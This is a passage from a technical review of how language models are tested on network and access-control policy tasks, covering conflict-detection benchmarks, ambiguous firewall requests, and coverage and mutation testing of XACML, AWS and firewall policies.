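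| Bandwidth | The rules together commit more than a link can carry | 90 |

These add up to 400. The other 37 violations are all on the campus network, and the paper doesn't give their type.

In a carelessly built benchmark, a model could score well by reporting a conflict whenever one rule contains "allow" and the other "block". To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of clauses, varied the verbs and built pairs in which only group membership decides the answer. Here is an example adapted from theirs, with the smaller groups added:

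```text
standing policy:  block the group dorms
new rule:         allow 19.16.1.1

network A:  19.16.1.1 is in west-wing; west-wing is in dorms
network B:  19.16.1.1 is in reading-room; reading-room is in library
```

To answer, a model has to find the machine's group, follow the chain of larger groups and check whether it reaches the dorms. The chain reaches them on network A, so the new rule lets through a machine that the policy blocks. On network B, the two rules don't conflict. The rules are identical on both networks, much as the code is identical in Amazon's deployment samples, so a model can't get the answer from their wording alone.

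Zhang and colleagues describe models that guessed when they lacked information about which machines belonged to which groups. In one case, a model treated a machine and a group as unrelated and missed a conflict. In another, it reasoned that a machine might belong to a group and reported a conflict without evidence.

### What changed when models could look up the facts

Zhang and colleagues report that fine-tuned models missed 35–48% of violations, and that misses fell by over 30 percentage points when models could query the network's state. Neither figure matches their detailed results well. In those results, three older methods that don't use language models missed 35–48%. The language models missed 32–58%, and the fine-tuned one, GPT-4.1, missed 57%.

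A random forest, a classifier that combines many simple decision trees, missed only 6% of violations and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless rules. Its hand-defined numerical features may have encoded facts such as group membership, or surface clues may have survived the shuffling. There is some evidence of surface clues, because Lumi, the older system that uses this classifier, dropped from an F1 of about 0.85 to 0.55 when the mix of network services changed.

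It is also unclear which facts the language models had. Zhang and colleagues say the prompts supplied the relevant network context as structured data, but they also attribute some failures to the model's lack of access to group membership.

A second experiment bears more directly on the cause. Five models each worked in three ways: with a simple prompt, with the raw network state plus step-by-step guidance, and with NetInspector. NetInspector gives a model six tools, which can list a group's members, find the path between two machines or look up a bandwidth limit, for example. The model must look something up before it gives a verdict. These are the numbers of missed violations, out of 437, and false alarms, out of 1,787 harmless rules:

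| Model | Missed: simple prompt | Missed: raw state | Missed: tools | False alarms: simple prompt | False alarms: raw state | False alarms: tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 | 23 | 19 | 57 | 144 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 | 49 | 53 | 5 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 | 87 | 66 | 11 | 72 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 | 76 | 84 | 83 | 135 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 | 105 | 116 | 573 | 154 | 83 |

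With the tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 4% of violations, down from 39%, and was the only model to improve by more than 30 points. The two GPT models improved by about 18 points and Qwen3-8B by 11. Gemini missed more violations with the tools, but without them it had flagged almost a third of the harmless rules.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the raw state and guidance accounted for nearly all of the reduction in misses. The tools mainly reduced its false alarms, from 144 to 29. This suggests that the model could find violations once it had the facts, but reported conflicts that didn't exist when it had to pick those facts out of a large block of data. The partial competence view explains this well.

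However, the raw state was supplied together with the guidance, so either could have caused the improvement. Guidance can also give a model the benchmark's definition of a conflict. NetInspector's prompt instructs the model to report a conflict if a guaranteed minimum plus a maximum cap reaches the link's capacity. In its example, the minimum is 40 megabits per second, the cap is 60 and the link carries 100. Many engineers would see no conflict, because a cap doesn't reserve bandwidth. A model could know every relevant fact, reason correctly and still fail such an item unless the prompt stated the convention. Bandwidth violations are the largest group in the benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues don't break down the results by type, so readers can't check how much the membership facts helped with hierarchy.

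They also tested whether models could translate requests into structured policies. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 has an F1 of 0.86 in their table but 0.67 in their text. Each F1 agrees with the precision and recall reported beside it, so a single wrong number can't explain the difference. Both scores are above the older method's 0.60. But the score measures how many words the output shares with a reference, which is weak evidence of what a policy permits.

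Researchers can also separate the causes by keeping the facts the same and changing how the model works through them. In *KubeGuard*, Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues (2025) had models write Kubernetes NetworkPolicies from the configuration files and traffic logs of two demonstration applications. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.750 with a single prompt and 0.935 with a chain of prompts for analysing the configuration, then analysing the logs, then writing the policy. Missing facts can't explain this improvement, because GPT-4o had the same files and logs both times.

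The result supports the idea that poor reasoning causes some of the errors, though the chain may also have given the model clearer instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved less, from 0.764 to 0.827. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with a single prompt asking it to reason step by step. All three are 2024 models.

### Contradictions stated in the text

Models do much better when the request contains everything needed to find a conflict. Masood and Nofal tested GPT-5.5 on 500 sets of network requirements, some of which contained a contradiction. In one example, one requirement bars geneva from reaching the address block 100.0.4.0/24 and another allows it.

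GPT-5.5 judged all 500 sets correctly, but the task requires little reasoning about networks. Masood and Nofal wrote a 43-line program that turns each sentence into a location, an address block and a verdict of reachable or unreachable, then checks for the same location and block with opposite verdicts. A small change would make the task require more reasoning. If the second requirement let geneva reach 100.0.4.128/25 instead, the contradiction would remain because that block lies inside the first one, but a program that checks only for identical blocks would miss it.

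GPT-5.5's perfect score doesn't show that the models in NetInspector-Bench failed only because they lacked facts. Those models were smaller, and small models also make mistakes on stated contradictions. The best of the seven that Masood and Nofal tested was right 84% of the time.

Their program is one of the intrinsic checks described earlier, so it can refute the answer "no conflict" but never prove it. Masood and Nofal built these checks into Touchstone, a system in which the seven small models vote and GPT-5.5 handles the cases they can't settle. Touchstone got seven of the 500 sets wrong, even though the check had a false-accept rate of 0% and GPT-5.5 made no errors on its own. These errors probably occurred because the check can't refute a false report of a conflict, so a mistaken vote for "conflict" would pass.

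The other checks let some wrong answers pass. When a model translates requirements into rules, Masood and Nofal use the check on places and addresses and also compare the number of rules with the number of requirements. If a model swapped the address blocks for geneva and barcelona, its output would pass both checks. The check on log entries is even weaker. A model writes a template with wildcards in place of the details, and the template passes if it can reproduce the original line. A template made entirely of wildcards can reproduce any line, which helps explain why this task had the highest false-accept rates.

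The conflict and translation items come from NetConfEval, a benchmark by Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues (2024). Red Hat Research Quarterly lists its four tasks: translating requirements into formal specifications, translating them into function calls, writing routing code and writing configurations for particular devices. KTH's *NetConfEval accepted at CoNEXT 2024* reports that small models could handle translation, but only larger ones such as GPT-4 could write code to control a network.

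Accuracy also fell as difficulty rose within the same task. According to *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo was close to 100% accurate on NetConfEval's simple translations but did worse on complex requirements. A translation needs only the information in the request, so the drop is more likely to come from reasoning or the request's length than from missing facts about the network. Newer models have narrowed this gap, and GPT-5.5 scored 99.2% on the 500 translation items that Masood and Nofal used. It solved only four of eight routing-code tasks, but eight tasks are too few to establish much.

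### Requests that could mean two things

Some errors have a third cause, which is that the operator's request is ambiguous. Suppose a firewall uses the first rule that matches and has these rules, with everything else denied:

```text
rule 100   deny    SSH   from 10.0.5.0/24   (guests)
rule 110   allow   SSH   from 10.0.1.0/24   (administrators)
```

The operator asks a model to let everyone on site log in to the training server at 10.0.9.9. The model writes a correct rule that allows SSH from 10.0.0.0/8 to that address. The rule admits guests if it is placed as rule 90, but if it is placed as rule 120, it admits everyone on site except guests. Neither facts about the network nor better reasoning can settle whether "everyone" includes guests.

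*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking the operator about a concrete case. A model writes the new rule on its own. A conventional analysis tool then compares the configurations that result from placing the rule in different positions, and finds a packet or route announcement that they treat differently. In the example, the question could be whether 10.0.5.7 should be able to connect to 10.0.9.9 over SSH. The operator can answer without studying the rule order.

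If the new rule overlaps with *k* existing rules, it has *k* + 1 positions that could matter. The tool starts with the middle one and discards half of the positions after each answer, so the number of questions is at most

⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉.

For 100 overlapping rules, the method takes seven questions. It assumes that a single position for the new rule can give the operator everything they want. The new rule can override rule 110 but not rule 100 if it goes between them, but no position lets it override rule 100 but not rule 110.

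Overlapping rules are common enough to matter. In a large cloud provider's network, Mondal and colleagues found overlaps in 69 of 237 different packet filters, and 48 of those filters had more than 20 overlaps. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 filters had overlapping rules that gave opposite decisions. The figure was about 18.6% after excluding the simple cases where one rule lay entirely inside another.

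In a small trial on an invented network, GPT-4 wrote every new rule for route announcements correctly on the first attempt, but the operator still had to answer 17 questions about where rules should go. The prototype could place a new rule only at the top or bottom of a list. Even so, the trial shows that a model can write a rule correctly and still need information about what the operator wants.

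Ambiguity may also account for errors when a model has a list of the network's machines and services. In *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration*, Taghiyev and Aslanbayli (2025) gave models such a list with each request, and about 85% of their handmade test cases passed. They attribute most failures to ambiguous requests or to unusual features of the firewall's own language. But they required an exact match with a reference answer. For instance, "HR laptops" might refer to a user group or to a group of addresses, and an answer that used a different group from the reference would fail even if both covered the same laptops.

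A tester who wants to study reasoning should either remove ambiguity from the request or count a clarifying question as a correct answer. In the second case, the test should also include clear versions of the same requests, because otherwise a model that always asks questions would get a perfect score.

### Testing what the network does

An operator can also let a model look for the facts itself. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *NetConfArena*, put models in charge of emulated networks with several routers. A model can read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostic tests, wait for changes to take effect and submit its work, with a limit of 20 turns. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves, such as whether a router sends traffic along the required path. The benchmark has 96 task templates with five versions of each, and Liu and colleagues ran all 480 tasks with four models,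 each with its reasoning mode on and off, for a total of 3,840 runs. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Reasoning mode | Average share of tests passed | Tasks passed in full | Text match with reference (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | On | 45.7% | 9.4% | 0.582 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 65.6% | 23.3% | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 72.8% | 42.1% | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 96.1% | 85.2% | 0.796 |
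| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 86.2% | 73.8% | 0.692 |

Qwen3-32B completed nearly twice as many tasks with reasoning on as with it off. The same facts were available both times, which suggests that poor reasoning had caused some of the failures. The configurations matched the reference text no better with reasoning on, so a tester who compared only the text would have missed the improvement.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with reasoning on, partly for a reason unrelated to networks. In 7.9% of its runs, it submitted without trying to configure anything. Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes sent several actions in one turn, received an error because the system accepts only one, and stopped.

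Some failures fit the imitation view better. In one run, the task gave addresses beginning with 192.168, but the model replaced them with its own scheme beginning with 10. The new addresses were consistent with each other, but the network no longer met the specification. The model wasn't missing a fact, because the task included the correct addresses. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may fall back on familiar patterns from their training data. They give examples of this and three other kinds of failure but no counts, so it isn't clear how common this kind is.

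Scores also varied a lot between versions of the same task, even though the versions differ only in details such as names, addresses and link types. Differences between versions accounted for a median of 56.7% of the variance in scores. This could mean that models depend on familiar details, but Liu and colleagues caution that randomness in the models' output may also contribute. Running each version several times would show how much of the variance comes from randomness.

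These behavioural tests are better at finding broken connections than unwanted access. They check for unwanted behaviour only if the task explicitly forbids it. If a task asked for developers to have access to the project server and didn't mention payroll, a configuration that gave them access to both would pass. Also, most of the tasks concern routing, so a high score is only indirect evidence of how well a model handles security rules.

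### A test that separates the causes

None of these studies changes the facts and the difficulty of the reasoning independently, and none includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. A factorial test, which tries every combination of the two, would separate them. For the rule that allows 19.16.1.1 and the policy that blocks the dorms, the four prompts could be:

| | Shallow rule | Deep rule |
|---|---|---|
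| **Facts given** | The machine is directly in dorms | The machine is in group 4, which is in group 9, which is in group 2, which is in dorms |
| **Facts withheld** | The prompt leaves out the machine's group | The prompt leaves out one link in the chain |

The model can answer "conflict", "no conflict" or "can't tell", and "can't tell" is correct whenever the prompt leaves out a fact. Each item that includes the facts also needs a paired version in which the chain ends in the library, and the model should get credit only if it judges both correctly.

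Everything else should stay the same. Each prompt should include a definition of a conflict, a statement that the block has no exceptions, and the same number of membership lines, with lines about other machines as filler. Otherwise the deep prompts would also be longer, and the tester couldn't tell whether depth or length had caused the errors. The test also needs plenty of items. NetInspector-Bench has only 63 hierarchy violations, and with that many items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction.

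Accuracy normally falls somewhat as the number of reasoning steps grows. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a four-step chain about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). A fall to 40% would be much larger than these per-step errors alone would produce, and would suggest that the model can't combine the steps.

The possible results favour different views:

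| Facts given, shallow | Facts given, deep | Facts withheld | Likely cause of errors | View favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly right | Guesses | The model doesn't notice that a fact is missing | Partial competence |
| Mostly right | Often wrong | Says it can't tell | The model loses track over several steps | Partial competence, with limited reasoning |
| Often wrong | Often wrong | Guesses | The model can't use even one stated fact | Imitation, if the errors follow the wording |

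A decoy would test whether the model's errors depend on wording. The tester withholds the group that 19.16.1.1 belongs to but adds the line "19.16.1.2 is in dorms". This line is worded almost like the missing fact but gives no information about 19.16.1.1. If the model starts to report a conflict, it is probably matching words, which is evidence of imitation. If it still answers that it can't tell, it is using the content of the line.

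A short program that follows the membership lines would answer every item with the facts given, however long the chain, and return "unknown" when a link is missing. If models often fail the deep items, that supports the verification view that such a program should do the job, as NetInspector's membership tool does. But the program needs the same facts as the model, so it won't find the conflict if the network's records omit a machine's group.

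## Which requests are needed to test one policy

Many of the tests described so far depend on which requests the tester chooses. A solver can compare a generated policy with a complete reference without trying individual requests, but when no such reference exists, the tester has to run the policy on particular requests and check its decisions. The tester also has to choose requests when asking a model what a policy allows. Coverage measures, which come from software testing, show how much of a policy a set of requests exercises. The weakest measure counts the rules that the requests reach, and the strongest counts the deliberately inserted faults that they reveal.

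### Full coverage that misses half the faults

Martin, Xie and Yu (2006), in *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*, defined two of the weaker measures. A request covers a rule if it matches the rule's principal, action and resource, whether or not the rule's condition holds. The measures are

**Rule coverage = rules covered ÷ all rules**

**Condition coverage = (conditions found true + conditions found false) ÷ (2 × all conditions)**

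Acme's intended policy has one rule with one condition, so two requests are enough to reach 100% on both measures. A developer asks to read `build.log` from inside the network in one request and from outside it in the other.

To find out what these requests would miss, the tester can run them on four mutants of the policy. The first widens the resource to `project-*`, the second widens the action from `s3:GetObject` to `s3:*`, the third drops the address condition, and the fourth changes Allow to Deny. A request catches a mutant if the mutant's decision differs from the original's, as in the cells in bold:

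| Developer's request | Intended policy | Wider resource | Wider action | No condition | Effect reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `project-data/build.log` from inside | allow | allow | allow | allow | **deny** |
| Read `project-data/build.log` from outside | deny | deny | deny | **allow** | deny |
| Read `project-payroll/salaries.csv` from inside | deny | **allow** | deny | deny | deny |
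| Write `project-data/build.log` from inside | deny | deny | **allow** | deny | deny |

The first two requests catch only the dropped condition and the reversed effect. Both of the mutants they miss give developers access that Acme didn't intend. Adding the payroll read and the write catches these too. The usual measure of this is

**Mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants that are not equivalent to the original**

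where a solver can identify the equivalent ones. The two extra requests raise the score from 50% to 100% but leave rule and condition coverage unchanged. Each of the four requests catches exactly one mutant, so the tester can't drop any of them.

A perfect score shows only that the requests catch the faults on the list. If a fifth mutant opened the files to everyone on the company network, the four requests would miss it because a developer makes all of them. They would also miss a mutant that shrank the address range to 203.0.113.0/25, because the inside address, 203.0.113.40, is in the half that remains. Catching both faults would take two more requests, a read by someone in another role and a read by a developer from the upper half of the range.

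### Coverage and fault detection in real policies

Martin and colleagues tested how well coverage predicts fault detection, using ten policies in XACML, a standard XML-based policy language. Some of the policies came from Fedora, a system for managing digital collections, and the others were examples from earlier research. A program generated 50 random requests for each policy. The requests reached every rule in eight of the ten policies but caught only 51.8% of the mutants on average.

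They then kept only the requests that added coverage, which left about four per policy. Coverage stayed the same, but the average share of mutants caught fell to 42.1%. Two sets of requests can therefore have the same coverage but catch different numbers of mutants.

Another limitation of the random requests was that the program built them only from values that appear in the policy. Acme's policy doesn't mention `project-payroll`, so the program would never have generated a request to read the payroll folder, however many requests it produced.

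Martin and Xie (2007), in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, used the same ten policies and one more, for a conference's paper-review system. They compared the random requests with requests from a tool called Cirg. For each rule, Cirg makes a copy of the policy with that rule's effect reversed, then looks for a request on which the original and the copy disagree. These are the results for the conference policy and for one of the larger Fedora policies:

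| Policy and method | Requests | Rule coverage | Condition coverage | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, random | 50 | 0% | no conditions | 0 of 82 |
| Conference, Cirg | 15 | 100% | no conditions | 79 of 82 |
| Fedora default, random | 50 | 92% | 75% | 31 of 157 |
| Fedora default, random, reduced | 6 | 92% | 75% | 10 of 157 |
| Fedora default, Cirg | 13 | 100% | 50% | 85 of 157 |

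Low coverage is a useful warning, as the conference policy shows, because requests that don't reach a rule can't catch faults in it. High coverage is much less informative. On the Fedora policy, the random requests had better condition coverage than Cirg's but caught far fewer mutants. Cirg probably did better because it chose requests that changed the policy's decision, whereas a random request can reach a rule without affecting the decision.

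These detection rates are probably too low, because Martin and Xie divided by all mutants, including any that were equivalent to the original. Their analysis tool didn't support enough of XACML to count the equivalent mutants reliably. Their requests caught fewer than 11% of the mutants that changed how rules or policies combine, but some of those may have been equivalent. If no request matches both an Allow and a Deny, for example, it makes no difference which takes precedence, so no request could catch a mutant that changes the precedence. Cirg and the random requests were tested on the same mutants, however, so equivalent mutants can't explain the difference between them.

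Tests written by people have gaps too. Martin and colleagues found that 11 handwritten requests for the conference policy reached 11 of its 15 rules. None checked the rule that lets the committee chair read papers. In a public set of XACML tests, 172 of 234 policies had full rule coverage but only 50% condition coverage, often because the policy's single test made its condition true. That set is meant to check software that evaluates XACML, not to test the policies thoroughly. But a tester who wrote only that kind of test for Acme's policy would try the read from inside the network and not learn whether outsiders could read the files.

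### Showing that each part matters

A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each part of a rule can change the rule's result by itself. If *n* parts must all hold, this takes *n* + 1 requests. Every part holds in one request, and only one part, a different one each time, fails in each of the others.

Acme's rule has four such parts: principal, action, resource and address. The tester starts with a developer's request to read `project-data/build.log` from inside the network, then changes the role, the action, the file and the address, one at a time. Unlike the four requests in the table, this set includes a request from someone who isn't a developer, so it would catch a policy that admitted everyone on the company network.

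When a rule lists alternatives, MC/DC tests each one separately. *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rule that denies off-campus access to guests and part-time staff. Suppose a fault removes part-time staff from the rule. A test with a guest still reaches the rule and gets the right answer, so the tests can cover every rule and still miss the fault. MC/DC also requires a test with a part-time employee, which catches the fault.

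Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2018), in *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies*, used a solver to generate requests that satisfied each measure, then ran them on mutants. They concluded that rule coverage was far from adequate and that MC/DC gave a very high level of assurance. Later experiments by the same researchers included policies on which all three measures did much worse. Xu and colleagues (2022) summarise the mutation scores:

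| Tests generated for | 2018 experiments | Lowest score in later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Rule coverage | 50–63.6% | 26% |
| Decision coverage | 62.5–96.6% | 50% |
| MC/DC | 97.7–100% | 50% |

Decision coverage here resembles condition coverage, but it also requires requests that don't match a rule's target and requests that cause an error, for example because a value has the wrong type. Tests of AWS policies similarly need requests with missing values. If a model made Acme's condition apply only when the request included an address, requests from ordinary inside and outside addresses would get the right answers. Only a request without an address, such as one through a private VPC endpoint, would show that the policy was too permissive.

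Even MC/DC doesn't guarantee that the tester will catch semantic drift. To make the resource part of Acme's rule fail, the tester could use `acme/marketing/plan.pdf`. That satisfies MC/DC, but both the intended and drifted policies deny the request. A solver that picks the values itself would be no more likely to expose the drift. Where the example policy by Xu and colleagues expects a location, some of their generated requests contain arbitrary strings such as "k" and "aav". These make the location test fail, but such strings would rarely match one of two similar patterns and not the other. The tester needs a path just outside the intended limit, such as `project-payroll/salaries.csv`.

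### Working back from a fault to a request

It is more reliable to start with a likely fault and work out which requests would reveal it. Xu and colleagues (2022) show that a request catches a fault exactly when it meets three constraints:

- **Reachability:** the request must cause the software to evaluate the faulty part of the policy.
- **Necessity:** the faulty part must give a different result from the original part.
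- **Propagation:** that difference must change the final decision.

Reachability and propagation are easy for Acme's drifted policy because it has only one rule, so no other rule can override the result. Necessity requires a path that matches `project-*` but not `project-data/*`, and the request has to meet the rule's other requirements, or neither version would allow it. Together, these constraints amount to ⟦drifted⟧ ∧ ¬⟦intended⟧, the formula that a solver used earlier to find the payroll read. The tester can repeat this for every mutant, but a mutant may also deny too much, so the tester also has to solve the formula with the two policies swapped. If neither formula has a solution, the mutant is equivalent and the tester can discard it.

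Propagation is harder to achieve in policies with several rules. The earlier policy allows developers to read `project-*` but denies them `project-payroll/*`. A read of the payroll folder matches both rules, so it gives 100% rule coverage. AWS denies it because the Deny takes precedence. If a fault turned the Allow into a Deny, developers would lose access to every project file, but AWS would still deny the payroll read and the test would pass. To catch this fault, the tester also needs to read a project file outside the payroll folder, where the Allow decides the outcome.

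This also explains why MC/DC can score badly. It ensures that each part of a rule can change that rule's result, but another rule may still hide the change. In the campus policy, 21 requests generated for MC/DC missed a mutant in which the rule about guests and part-time staff denied everyone off campus. Directors and deputies still had access under other rules, which took precedence. For example, a request from a full-time engineer off campus would catch the mutant, because no rule in the original policy applied to that person.

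XACML treats "no rule applies" and "deny" as different results, so Xu and colleagues count this mutant as faulty. The fault would be harmless in AWS, which would refuse the engineer in both cases. Mutation scores from XACML therefore don't carry over exactly to other policy languages.

Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2020), in *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies*, generated requests directly from mutants and achieved perfect mutation scores. They found that this was feasible on a large scale, but that finding the smallest set of requests could be impractical because removing duplicates took a lot of computation. They built the requests to catch the same mutants they used for scoring, so the perfect scores show only that a tester can catch every fault on a given list, which may omit faults that matter.

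For generated policies, the list should therefore include mistakes that models are likely to make. None of the eleven kinds of mutation that Martin and Xie used would have changed `project-data/*` to `project-*`. Some made a whole rule apply to every request or to none, and Martin and Xie acknowledged that policies also need finer changes to individual values. A tester could add a wildcard in the wrong place, a missing exception or an address range of the wrong size. Requests that catch all of these mistakes would test a model much better than requests that only reach every rule.

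### Firewalls and networks

*Systematic structural testing of firewall policies* (Hwang, Xie and colleagues, 2008) defines similar measures for firewall tests: coverage of rules, of predicates (the whole test a packet must pass to match a rule) and of clauses (the parts of that test, such as the check on the source address). It describes three ways to generate test packets: at random, by solving for one rule at a time, and by solving for several rules together.

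The last method matters because an earlier rule can intercept a packet meant to test a later one. In the correct version of the earlier filter, rule 100 denies SSH from the guest network, 10.0.5.0/24, and rule 200 allows it from 10.0.0.0/8. A solver given only rule 200's conditions could return 10.0.5.7, but rule 100 would block that packet first. To ensure that the packet reaches rule 200, the solver also needs a constraint that excludes guest network addresses.

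In the faulty version, the rule that allows everyone comes first, so no packet can reach the rule that denies guests. This makes full rule coverage impossible, which is a useful warning. Martin and colleagues suggest removing unreachable parts of a policy, as programmers remove dead code, but here guests would still have access. The administrator has to move the rule that denies guests above the rule that allows everyone.

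Tests also have to include traffic that should get through, because a tester who tried only forbidden packets would approve a firewall that blocked everything. Chen, Liu and colleagues write in *First Step Towards Automatic Correction of Firewall Policy Faults* that most real firewalls have faults that either let in malicious traffic or block legitimate traffic.

When a connection has to pass through several filters, one filter can hide faults in another. In Kubernetes, for example, if the sender's policy blocks the test connection, the result doesn't show whether the receiver's policy would allow it. The tester therefore needs to connect from a pod whose outbound rules allow the connection, then check whether the receiver accepts it.

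### Tests written by another model

All of these methods require someone to supply the right decision for each request. Reparo, the system by Mostofa and colleagues that writes policies from existing software, uses a second model to supply these decisions. In their study, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the policies, and GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 wrote the tests. The study didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

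The researchers had good reason not to use the developers' policies as the answer key. In the 228 repositories, official validation tools rejected 40.6% of the OpenFGA models, 52.7% of the Rego policies and 55.7% of the Cedar statements. (OpenFGA is a language that derives access from relationships, such as owning a document or belonging to a team.) Some failures had minor causes. In one repository, all four OpenFGA files became valid once the researchers added a missing configuration file.

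Where the application's code and documentation supported both outcomes, the test-writing model created a pair of requests that differed in one respect, one that should be allowed and one that should be denied. This is close to the method behind MC/DC, and it kept the tests balanced. The correct answer was to allow access in between 41% and 56% of the tests, so a policy that always gave the same answer would have failed at least 41% of them.

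As reported earlier, the OpenFGA policies agreed with the tests most often and the Rego policies least often. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. About 82% of the OpenFGA decisions depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego decisions depended on six or more. The scores therefore don't show that models understand OpenFGA better than the other languages.

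Two reviewers checked 390 tests, 130 for each language, and confirmed 91.5% of those for Rego. If every faulty Rego test had caused a disagreement, faulty tests would account for 8.5 of the roughly 20 to 24 percentage points of disagreement. The policies would still have been wrong in about 11% to 15% of tests. This estimate is rough because a test could also fail the review for being ambiguous or incomplete.

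Many parts of the policies went untested. Mostofa and colleagues report structural coverage, which counts rules in Cedar, relationships in OpenFGA and executable lines in Rego:

| Language | Tests from one model | Tests from both models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 56.3–70.2% | 70.6–75.3% |
| OpenFGA | 51.3–78.1% | 75.0–82.7% |
| Rego | 60.0–68.1% | 76.5–82.1% |

Combining the tests helped because the two models exercised different parts of each policy. But the combined tests still did not reach about 25% to 29% of the Cedar rules, and the agreement scores do not show whether those rules were right.

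### When the evidence is incomplete

In another experiment, Mostofa and colleagues removed some of the material from which DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote Cedar policies for 12 repositories. They ran every version on the same 442 tests, which a model had written from the complete material:

| Material given to the policy writer | Valid statements | Agreement with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Code, comments and documentation | 86 | 91.9% |
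| Comments and documentation | 64 | 58.4% |
| Code and documentation | 53 | 55.9% |
| Code and comments | 40 | 47.7% |
| Code only | 47 | 63.8% |
| Documentation only | 54 | 57.9% |
| Comments only | 52 | 52.0% |

Nearly all the statements were valid whatever material was provided, but agreement fell by at least 28 points when any of it was missing. Mostofa and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to missing rules, which fits the smaller number of statements. Cedar denies requests by default, so an empty policy passes every test that expects a denial. If these tests were as balanced as the study's other Cedar tests, an empty policy would have scored about 45%, only slightly below the worst score.

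The experiment is good evidence that policies written from partial information leave things out. It is weaker evidence about what each source contributes, because adding a second source sometimes lowered the score, from 63.8% with code alone to 55.9% with code and documentation and 47.7% with code and comments. More material shouldn't have made the policies less accurate if the model used it well, so chance may have played a large part. Repeating each condition several times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

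### Omitted rules and shared mistakes

These tests could detect missing rules because the model that wrote the tests was given more complete material than the policy's author. Rule coverage can't detect missing rules because it counts only the rules in the generated policy. Suppose Acme asks a model to let developers read every project file except those in the payroll folder, and the model writes the Allow rule but omits the Deny rule. A single request to read `project-data/build.log` reaches the only rule, so rule coverage is 100% even though developers can read the payroll files.

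Claude Sonnet 5's policy for the monitoring platform whose OpenFGA files lacked a configuration file agreed with all 34 tests from GPT-5.4 and 23 of 24 from GLM-5.2. But the model had recovered the relationships from only one of the platform's modules, because the material it received lacked information about the rest. The test-writing models had to use the names of the types and relationships in the generated policy, so they couldn't test any that were missing from it.

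To find omissions, the tester should derive requests from the requirements, or from a reference policy if there is one. Removing one rule at a time from the reference creates mutants that resemble the output of a model that omitted a rule, and a solver can find requests for which a mutant and the reference give different decisions. Coverage of the generated policy is still useful for finding extra rules. If requests that cover all the requirements never trigger a rule in the generated policy, that rule may grant access that the requirements don't call for.

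Reparo's condition coverage for Cedar is also weaker than Martin and colleagues' measure. It counts a condition as covered once any test evaluates it, whether the result is true or false. In a Cedar version of Acme's policy, the read from inside the network alone would give 100% coverage, even though it can't show whether the condition is missing. The reported Cedar figures, 69–78% for one test-writing model, would probably be lower if the tests had to make each condition both true and false. The OpenFGA measure is stricter, because a relationship counts in full only if the tests include both an allowed and a denied request.

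The way Reparo corrects its tests can also make a policy look better than it is. When a test and the policy disagree, the test-writing model rechecks the test's expected decision against the source material. This can fix errors. In the bookshop described earlier, a test expected a denial until the model noticed a code comment that granted the access. But the system doesn't recheck the expected decision when the test and the policy agree.

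Suppose there are 100 tests. The policy is wrong on ten, the expected answer is wrong on ten, and five of these are the same tests. On those five, the policy's answer matches the wrong expected answer, so only ten tests show a disagreement and agreement starts at 90%. A perfect recheck of the disagreements corrects the five expected answers that were wrong, which raises agreement to 95% even though the policy is still right on only 90% of the tests.

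For Cedar, Mostofa and colleagues also made a more independent check by comparing the generated policies with the developers' own in 20 repositories where the developers' policies were fully valid. They withheld the developers' policies from both sets of models, although some may have been in the models' training data. The generated and original policies gave the same decision on 83.9% to 86.5% of 1,450 requests. This comparison can reveal errors that both sets of models share, but only if the requests, which the test-writing models chose, expose them.

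In a photo-sharing application, one of the developers' rules let a single user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The generated policies let any logged-in user view it, yet they passed all 16 tests, with full rule and condition coverage. Mostofa and colleagues describe the change as a sensible generalisation, and the album's name suggests that they may be right. But the researchers had withheld the rule about JoePublic, so the models had little reason to write a test in which another user should be refused. Someone would have to ask the developers whether the album was meant for everyone.

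## How well a test set represents the rules

A set of requests can catch every likely fault in Acme's policy and still show only how a model handles that one policy. The policy has a single Allow, so a model could pass every test without knowing that a Deny takes precedence over an Allow. A test set must include the features that make rules hard to interpret, in several languages, and test each feature in more than one way to support a claim about security rules in general.

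### A grid of features, tests and languages

Six features come up repeatedly in the misreadings described so far. Each has some counterpart in AWS access policies, in first-match firewalls and in Kubernetes network policies:

| Feature | AWS access policy | First-match firewall | Kubernetes network policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny precedence | A Deny overrides every Allow | The earlier rule applies | No deny rules, so permissions add up |
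| Negated elements | NotResource | Any source except 10.0.5.0/24 | An address block with an exception |
| Absent values | A request without a source address | A ping, which has no port | A pod without the label the rule tests |
| Wildcards | `project-*` | 0.0.0.0/0 | An empty selector, which matches every pod |
| Overlapping ranges | `project-*` and `project-payroll/*` | 10.0.0.0/8 and 10.0.5.0/24 | Two address blocks that share addresses |
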